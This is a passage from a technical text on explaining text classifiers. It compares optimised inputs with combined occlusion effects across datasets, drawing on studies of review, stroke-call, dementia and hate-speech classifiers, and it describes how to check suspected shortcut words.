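The out-of-distribution objection applies even more to optimised inputs than to vocabulary sweeps, because an optimiser searches far more inputs, most of which nobody would write. The highest-scoring text it finds may therefore reveal a flaw that no ordinary document would trigger.

The usual reply is to reward fluency as well as activation. Thompson and colleagues maximise

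a(t) − λ × H(t)

where H(t) is the average of −ln p(token | the tokens before it), according to a language model. H is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. For 12-token extracts from the Pile, its average was 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treat values below 6 as within the normal range.

The weight λ can decide which text scores higher. One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, had an activation of 10.16 for a jumble of symbols and words ending in "example,", with H = 8.16, and 7.34 for "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with H = 3.48. At λ = 0.1 the jumble scores 9.34 and the readable text 6.99, but at λ = 1 the readable text scores higher, with 3.86 to the jumble's 2.00. Since no value suits every neuron, Thompson and colleagues search with eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once and let the user choose among the results. With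 their settings, each search takes 76,800 runs of the model, or about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

The readable texts showed that this neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", and to misspellings such as "exmaple", which a dataset search would rarely find. But this description holds only for activations above 5, and many unrelated texts produced lower activations. For a neuron in an earlier layer, even the texts that activated it most strongly had no clear common theme.

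Thompson and colleagues also maximised the score of a chosen next word, which is the closest of their targets to a class score. When the target was "dog", they had to ban that word from the text because the search often repeated it. One of the remaining solutions began with "canine not running". A search on a film-review classifier could similarly keep producing ratings, and banning them would be a simple way to find out what else raises the score.

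Requiring fluency removes some of the advantage that constructed texts have over dataset search. For random directions in Pythia's internal vectors, constructed texts reached the highest values when there was no limit on H. When H had to be below 6, the best extracts from 100 million tokens of the Pile did slightly better. For the "example" neuron, however, constructed texts still exceeded the dataset's activations by 1 to 1.5 at an H of 4.

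It is also unclear whether the penalty makes results easier to interpret. When Cardoso and colleagues added it to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, larger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters, one of them an author, then scored texts for 60 features from 1 to 5, and the penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. ADAPT's texts received higher ratings, and texts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret. However, the raters could see a description of each feature and its top dataset examples, so they were judging whether a text showed a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one.

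*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a larger set of tests that current methods struggle to produce text that is both fluent and strongly effective. In one test, a search with a fluency penalty had to rewrite a sentence so that a language model would call a healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles and fever, which exploited the medical meaning of "rash".

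For a text classifier, the penalty requires a separate language model that uses the same tokens, because the classifier doesn't predict words. Fluency is also only a partial test of whether a text is normal for the classifier, since a fluent recipe may be unlike anything in a collection of film reviews.

### Misleading visualisations

An optimised input can misrepresent a network even when the search works as intended, though the experiments showing this used image models, not text classifiers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered an image classifier so that the optimised images for its classes no longer matched its behaviour on photographs. They added a detector that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation. A unit would still respond to feathers in photographs but would respond to doughnuts in artificial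 images, so gradient ascent produced a picture of doughnuts. After they altered every class this way, accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They manipulated another network without a detector, by adding components that stay inactive for photographs but respond to the extreme activations that optimisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical optimised images, and accuracy did not change. *Gradient Slingshots* (2025) also shows this kind of manipulation in image models. A similar trick seems feasible for text, since a detector could probably tell gibberish from ordinary writing, but these experiments don't show that it works.

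Deliberate manipulation may be rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered image classifier. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's optimised image with those produced by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised image was roughly as dissimilar to photographs of its own class as photographs of different classes were to each other. It became more similar only in the later layers. A text classifier could be tested the same way, by comparing constructed texts with real documents that have the same label.

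Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's highest and lowest points are not enough to predict its values elsewhere, except under very restrictive assumptions. This applies to text classifiers too. The example classifier gives its top score of 6.5 to texts that contain "good", "8/10" and either "excellent" or "superb", and don't contain "not". Another classifier could start at −1 and add 7.5 only when all these conditions hold. It would have the same best texts and the same top score, but it would label "excellent film" negative. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using optimised inputs to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other methods, including examples from a dataset.

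## One prediction or the whole dataset: the two methods compared

Occlusion explains one document at a time. To compare it with activation maximisation, an analyst has to measure a word's effect in every document that contains the word and combine the results.

Of the two global results, activation maximisation finds the words that could change the classifier's output most, while combined occlusion effects show which words do change it across a collection of real documents. The same word can rank near the top by one measure and near the bottom by the other.

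### A thousand reviews

Suppose the example classifier labels 1,000 film reviews. "Good" occurs in 300 of them, and 60 of those also contain "not". "Excellent" occurs in 100 reviews, "8/10" in 2 and "superb" in none. For simplicity, assume that "not" occurs only in those 60 reviews and that no other two of these words occur in the same review.

"Good" has an effect of 2 in 240 reviews and −1 in the other 60, so its effects add up to 480 − 60 = 420. The table compares these sums with the scores from a vocabulary sweep:

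| Word | Reviews that contain it | Sum of occlusion effects | Score of the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 300 | 420 | 1 |
| excellent | 100 | 300 | 2 |
| 8/10 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| superb | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| not | 60 | −180 | −1 |

The sweep ranks "8/10" above "good", but the sum for "good" is 84 times as large as the sum for "8/10". Both results are correct. The sums explain the labels in this collection, which depended heavily on "good" and hardly at all on "8/10". The sweep shows how the classifier would respond to words that are rare or absent in this collection.

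The difference matters when the documents change. Removing "8/10" wherever it occurs would change only two labels. But adding it to the 658 reviews that the classifier labels negative would make them all positive, since the scores of 598 would rise from −1 to 1.5 and those of the 60 with "not good" from −2 to 0.5. Anyone could fool the classifier with this one token, and the same weakness would cause accidental errors on a website where most reviews end with a rating.

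Unlike the sweep, the sums show the role of "not", because the real reviews contain the "good" that "not" acts on.

Summing takes more computation than sweeping BERT's vocabulary. It requires 121,000 runs for 1,000 reviews of 120 words each, while the sweep requires 30,522 much shorter runs.

### Other ways to combine the effects

Adding up a word's effects favours frequent words and lets positive and negative effects cancel. *TopEx* (2023), which combines Shapley values across documents, calls summation the traditional approach but adds up absolute values to prevent cancelling. In the example, this raises the total for "good" from 420 to 540. It also hides the direction of the effects, so "not" would look like a word that supports a label. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately (480 and −60 for "good") prevents cancelling and preserves the direction.

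*TopEx* also offers a version that divides each total by the number of times the word appears. Using signed effects, the averages are 3 for "excellent", 2.5 for "8/10" and 1.4 for "good". This removes the influence of frequency, but the average for "8/10" comes from only two reviews. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) notes a related weakness in a measure that divides the number of times explanations select a word by the word's total occurrences. A rare word and a frequent one get the same score if explanations select them at the same rate. The ranking by Li and colleagues also averaged over the examples that contained a word, which may be why unusual words such as "stillborn" and "eye-popping" were among the top ten for their bidirectional LSTM.

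The usual remedy is to ignore words below some minimum frequency. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Class Explanations* for a BERT classifier that predicts whether a speech in the Swedish parliament came from a Moderate or a Social Democrat. They took the ten words with the strongest LIME scores in each correctly classified speech, divided each word's total score by its number of occurrences and dropped words found in two speeches or fewer. The top words for the Moderates included "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency" (each a single word in Swedish), and the bottom words were "as" and two forms of "one".

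This ranking is easier to read than one full of common words, but it may understate what the classifier uses. The classifier was right on 80% of 2,000 speeches, while two people who tried 100 speeches were right on 58% and 56%. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the classifier did better partly because it detected small differences in how often the parties use common words. If "also" shifts the score slightly in nearly every speech, the sum of those shifts could be large while their average stays near zero. Setting a minimum frequency has a similar drawback, because it would drop "8/10" from the 1,000 reviews along with the accidental words.

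Another option is to rank each word by its largest effect in any document. This gives "excellent" 3, "8/10" 2.5 and "good" 2, the same order as the sweep. The largest effect therefore comes closer to showing how large an effect a word could have, at least for words that occur in the collection.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, built such lists for newsgroup topics, using LRP scores instead of occlusion effects. For a linear classifier based on word frequencies, the twenty strongest words for medicine included "she" because a single post contained it 18 times, and there is no evidence that it mattered in any other post. The list for space included the name "henry" because 79.1% of its 201 occurrences in the training posts were in that group. Both entries correctly describe what the classifier had learned to use, even though they look like errors.

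The lists for a convolutional network contained fewer such oddities, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate (80.1% and 80.2%). Some of the network's strongest words never occurred in the training posts. The network could still respond to them because it used ready-made embeddings, in which a new word can resemble familiar ones. A list of words associated with a label in the training data would have missed these words.

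### Stroke calls in Copenhagen

Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*, combined occlusion effects on a much larger scale. They wanted to help call-takers on a Copenhagen medical helpline recognise strokes. A speech recognition program transcribed each call, and five small neural networks classified the transcript from its words and letter sequences. In 344,030 test calls from 2021, 757 of which concerned a stroke, the system found 63.0% of the strokes and the call-takers found 52.7%. Of the system's alarms, 24.9% were correct, compared with 17.1% of the call-takers'.

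To measure the effect of a word w in a call d, they removed every instance of the word from the transcript and averaged the change in score over the five networks:

i(d, w) = average of (z for the full call − z for the call without w)

Removing every instance prevents repeated words from hiding one another's effects, and using the score z avoids saturation. They then ranked the words by the sum of signed squares:

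r(w) = Σ_d sign(i(d, w)) × i(d, w)²

Squaring the effects before summing them favours rare words with large effects over common words with small ones. A word with an effect of 0.1 in each of 10,000 calls has a plain sum of 1,000, while a word with an effect of 3 in each of 50 calls has a plain sum of 150. With squaring, the first word's sum is 100 and the second's is 450.

In the 1,000 reviews, "good" gets 240 × 2² − 60 × 1² = 900 and "excellent" gets 100 × 3² = 900, so they tie. "8/10" gets 2 × 2.5² = 12.5, which is 1.4% of the score for "good", up from 1.2% under plain summation. Squaring therefore does little to raise the relative score of a word that occurs only twice.

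Wenstrup and colleagues ranked words separately in the 1,897 calls that the system classified as strokes and in the 342,133 others. These are some of the top thirty words for the first group, in English translation:

| Rank | Word | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ambulance | 1,680 |
| 2 | blood clot | 895 |
| 3 | left | 1,108 |
| 5 | double vision | 84 |
| 7 | suddenly | 783 |
| 9 | side | 1,139 |
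| 16 | difficulties speaking | 44 |
| 30 | not making sense | 14 |

"Double vision" ranks above "side" although it occurs 84 times rather than 1,139, so its average signed square must be more than 13 times as large. Most of the words name the condition, its symptoms, the affected side of the body or a sudden onset. In the other calls, the words that lowered the score most included "tetanus", "pregnant", "cut" and "bandage".

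Wenstrup and colleagues conclude that the system relied on relevant features, but the top word on the list, "ambulance", is a reason for caution. Call-takers on this line rarely send ambulances, so the word may indicate that the call-taker has already recognised an emergency. The researchers also suggest that the system learned to mimic call-takers. A system that depends on this word would help least with the strokes that call-takers miss. "O'clock" and Amager, a part of Copenhagen, were among the six words that lowered the score most in the other calls. They may also reflect the call-taker's judgement, if call-takers mention them when booking appointments for minor complaints. Deleting "ambulance" from every transcript and counting how many strokes the system still finds would measure how much it depends on that word.

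About three quarters of the system's alarms were false, so the list describes its alarms rather than strokes. The system also missed about 280 strokes. Because the list is drawn from alarms, finding the words that led to those errors would require a separate ranking for the missed strokes.

### Grouping documents instead of ranking words

A single list can hide a shortcut that affects only some documents. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore grouped documents by the words that mattered in them. They scored the tokens using gradients instead of occlusion, but the procedure works with any word scores:

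1. Score every token in every document.
2. Represent each document by its five highest-scoring tokens and their scores.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group documents with similar representations.
4. Read the tokens with the highest average score in each group.

They first tested this on short film reviews into which they had inserted pairs of artificial words that fixed the label. One group contained all 227 of these reviews and no others. They then took 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative and sorted them into five groups. Four groups had top words such as "terrible", "worst" and "boring". The fifth group, with 5% of the reviews, had the top words "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2".

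These tokens came from ratings, the same shortcut that Rajwadi and colleagues found by occlusion and Lopes by input optimisation. In the fifth group, 98% of the reviews contained a rating. The group included only half of the sample's 245 reviews with ratings, mostly because the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens. When the researchers grouped the reviews by their average word embeddings instead, at most 16% of the reviews in any group had ratings. However, the method ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "not bad, good" from "not good, bad".

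Combining scores across documents doesn't correct scores that are wrong to begin with. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a classifier that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. They used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and averaged each word's scores over 48 transcripts and five training runs. To exclude chance results, they considered only words occurring at least ten times and in at least five transcripts on average.

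For each word, they computed the average score and the average absolute score. The two differ when a word's score is positive in some cases and negative in others. "Good" in the 1,000 reviews had an average score of 1.4 and an average absolute score of 1.8. For "cookies", which describes part of the picture, the averages were 0.11 and 0.30.

The words that pointed most strongly towards dementia were "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies". They come from the picture or ordinary conversation and have no obvious connection with the disease. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde repeated the analysis with Shapley values for one training run, only 11 of the 20 strongest words still pointed in the same direction, barely more than expected by chance. Masking the 5% of tokens that pointed most strongly towards dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia by just 0.008, and masking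 the top 50% raised it by 0.032.

The researchers acknowledge that the results of the larger deletions may be affected by how unusual a text is with half its tokens masked. Even so, the small effect at 5% gives little reason to trust the list. Averaging reduced random variation between documents and training runs, but it could not make the underlying scores match the classifier. Occlusion is less prone to this problem because it measures actual changes in the classifier's output, though the choice of replacement can still distort the results.

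### Both methods on one hate-speech classifier

*Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers* (Wang, 2018) applies occlusion, dataset search and a vocabulary sweep to the same network. The dataset contains 24,802 tweets, with 5.8% labelled as hate speech, 77.4% as offensive but not hateful and 16.8% as neither. Hate speech is defined as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade its members. The network passes word embeddings through a convolutional layer and then a recurrent one, takes the highest value of each of 100 neurons across the tweet, and computes probabilities for the three classes.

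For occlusion, Wang replaced each token in turn with the unknown-word token and coloured the tweet according to the resulting probabilities. The displays suggested four kinds of error:

- In many long tweets, especially ones wrongly labelled offensive, the prediction depended on a single word or a two-word phrase.
- In other long tweets, mostly hate speech, no single word had much effect.
- Some predictions depended on meaningless sequences, such as one that crossed the boundary between two sentences.
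- Some predictions confused hateful with offensive language. In one tweet, the label "offensive" depended heavily on "those god damn" but not on a racial slur in the same tweet.

Wang attributes the first two errors to the convolutional layer, which may lose the order of words or spread their influence too widely. The second error could also come from redundant slurs, or from saturation, because the displays show probabilities. Removing the suspected words together and measuring the class scores would help distinguish these explanations.

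Another weakness is the replacement, the unknown-word token. Wang notes that its embedding was random, whereas the other words had meaningful embeddings from pretraining, so a different random vector might have produced a different display. It is also unclear which class the displays describe, since the text gives the true class and the caption gives the predicted one, and these differ when a tweet is misclassified.

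For dataset search, Wang retrieved the tweets that most activated each of the 100 neurons in the last hidden layer. One neuron responded to "you" followed by a noun phrase, another to runs of several abusive words, a third to tweets about sport and a fourth to tweets in Dutch. The sport and Dutch tweets were in the dataset because the original researchers had searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech. The term "yankee" brought in the tweets about sport, and "hoe", an ordinary Dutch word for "how", brought in the tweets in Dutch.

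Many of the other neurons were too general to interpret. Several responded to a common sexist insult, but none clearly separated its sexist uses from its colloquial ones. Rarer and more ambiguous slurs, such as "cracker", didn't appear in any neuron's top tweets. Wang didn't report the neurons' output weights, so the search doesn't show which class each neuron supports.

For the sweep, Wang placed each word in the dataset after "they call you". Wang chose this phrase because both nouns and adjectives fit it and it is more neutral than "you are". After removing words with non-alphabetical characters and words found in fewer than two distinct tweets, Wang was left with 101 terms that made the network label the sentence as hate speech.

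Wang compared the terms with Hatebase and with random selections of words:

| Hatebase terms | Found by the sweep | Found at random |
|---|---|---|
| Base forms | 13 of 182 (7.1%) | 1.1% |
| Plurals | 13 of 91 (14.3%) | 1.1% |
| Both | 26 of 273 (9.5%) | 1.0% |

The sweep found about nine times as many Hatebase terms as random selection, so it was clearly finding words related to hate speech. It did better on plurals, perhaps because the labels define hate speech as an attack on a group. But agreement with a lexicon is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness, and a higher figure would not necessarily have been better. The original researchers used Hatebase to collect the data, so 24,234 of the tweets contain at least one of its terms, but annotators labelled only 1,430 as hate speech. A network that classified every tweet containing a Hatebase term as hate speech would be wrong about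 most tweets.

The other 75 terms are more informative. They include "blacks" and "jews", neutral adjectives that can become derogatory when used as nouns, and words such as "arrested" and "wedlock". They also include spellings from informal dialects, such as "des" for "these" and "boutta" for "about to". These words are harmless, but they often occur alongside slurs in the data, and Wang concludes that the network is biased against certain ways of writing. Some of the terms may instead come from Dutch. "Deze", which Wang lists with the dialect spellings, and "en" are both ordinary Dutch words, and the dataset search had already found a neuron for Dutch tweets.

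The sweep shows only that these words can produce the label "hate speech" after "they call you". Nobody would write "They call you boutta", so the network's response to it may not reflect how it treats real tweets. Wang used one carrier and recorded the label instead of ranking the scores, so we can't tell from the results how close the carrier was to that label before the word was added. A word that appeared in just two tweets could also qualify, though its summed effect over the dataset might be tiny.

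Wang applied occlusion to individual tweets but didn't combine the effects across the dataset. Removing "boutta" from every tweet that contains it would show whether the word raises the hate score in real use and whether it changes any labels.

### Checking a suspect word

Both kinds of list produce suspects. A sweep may exaggerate a word's importance because the carrier is odd, and a sum of occlusion effects may understate it because the word is rare or redundant. The same check works for both:

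1. Find the documents that contain the word and read it in context.
2. Remove every instance of the word from those documents, using at least two replacements, and record how the scores and labels change.
3. Insert the word into documents that don't contain it and record the same changes.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with comparison words of similar frequency.

The search in the first step should match whole words. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, warns that a simple string search also matches parts of longer words, such as "goodbye" for "good". Reading the matches can explain a puzzling entry. Saynova and colleagues found the Swedish word for "budget bill" among the explanations for both parties, probably because each party mentions it in a different context. They recommend reading the 20 words on either side of each occurrence.

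The second step measures what a word does in existing documents, and the third what it could do in others. Ebert and colleagues carried out both on a BERT classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They compared ten words chosen from their combined gradient scores, ten words with the strongest statistical association with the toxic label, and thirteen terms for social groups from an earlier study of bias. They inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic comments, and masked it wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones. The table gives the average change in the probability of "toxic":

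| Source of the words | Inserted into non-toxic comments | Masked in toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gradient scores | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Association with the label | +0.31 | −0.22 |
| Terms for social groups | +0.06 | −0.12 |

The words from the gradient scores had the largest effects in both tests, which is good evidence that the classifier relied on them. The small average for the group terms doesn't show that every term had a small effect. The standard deviation of their effects on insertion was 0.08, larger than the average, and the classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. An analyst should therefore report each word separately.

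A substitution that preserves the meaning is often more convincing than a deletion. Replacing "boutta" with "about to" keeps the tweet's meaning and grammar intact. If the probability of hate speech then falls in most tweets, the classifier is reacting to the spelling. Similarly, "8/10" can be changed to "3/10" without changing the prose. A classifier that judges the prose should give the same label.

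Once editing has confirmed that the classifier relies on an unwanted word, the developer can retrain it on altered data. One option is to delete all ratings from the training reviews, so that the new classifier has to learn from the prose. Because it will not have been trained on ratings, the developer should also delete them from the reviews it receives later. Alternatively, the developer can keep the original reviews and add copies of each with the same label but randomly chosen ratings. The ratings in the copies don't predict the label, so training on them should make the classifier rely less on ratings.

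The new examples should differ from those the classifier already handles well. Ebert and colleagues examined 487 comments that contained "gay" and found groups of non-toxic ones in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" also had high scores. The classifier apparently already recognised neutral discussions of sexuality, so adding more of them would help little. Ebert and colleagues therefore recommend collecting non-toxic comments that use "gay" in other contexts.

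Automatic versions of this remedy need care. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring quarter of tokens in each text with a language model's suggestions, and keeps the altered text for training only if the predicted label stays the same. This filter is meant to preserve the sentiment, but it may discard the most useful examples. The example classifier labels "riveting, 8/10" positive because of the rating alone. If an ordinary noun replaces the rating, the label changes to negative and the filter rejects the new text, even though training on such reviews would teach the classifier to do without ratings.

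To judge the result, the developer should compare the old and new classifiers on reviews without ratings and on reviews with misleading ones. Accuracy on the ordinary test set may fall, because the shortcut worked there too. If it doesn't fall, the old classifier may still have relied on the ratings, since a retrained network can do without something the old one used, as Li and colleagues found with word embeddings. The developer therefore has to test the old classifier on edited real documents before retraining.

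The new classifier needs the same checks as the old one. If the developer deleted "8/10" and similar numbers from the training reviews but left "eight out of ten" and "four stars", a sweep over single words could miss the new shortcut, because these phrases are several words long. Occluding whole phrases in the reviews would detect it.
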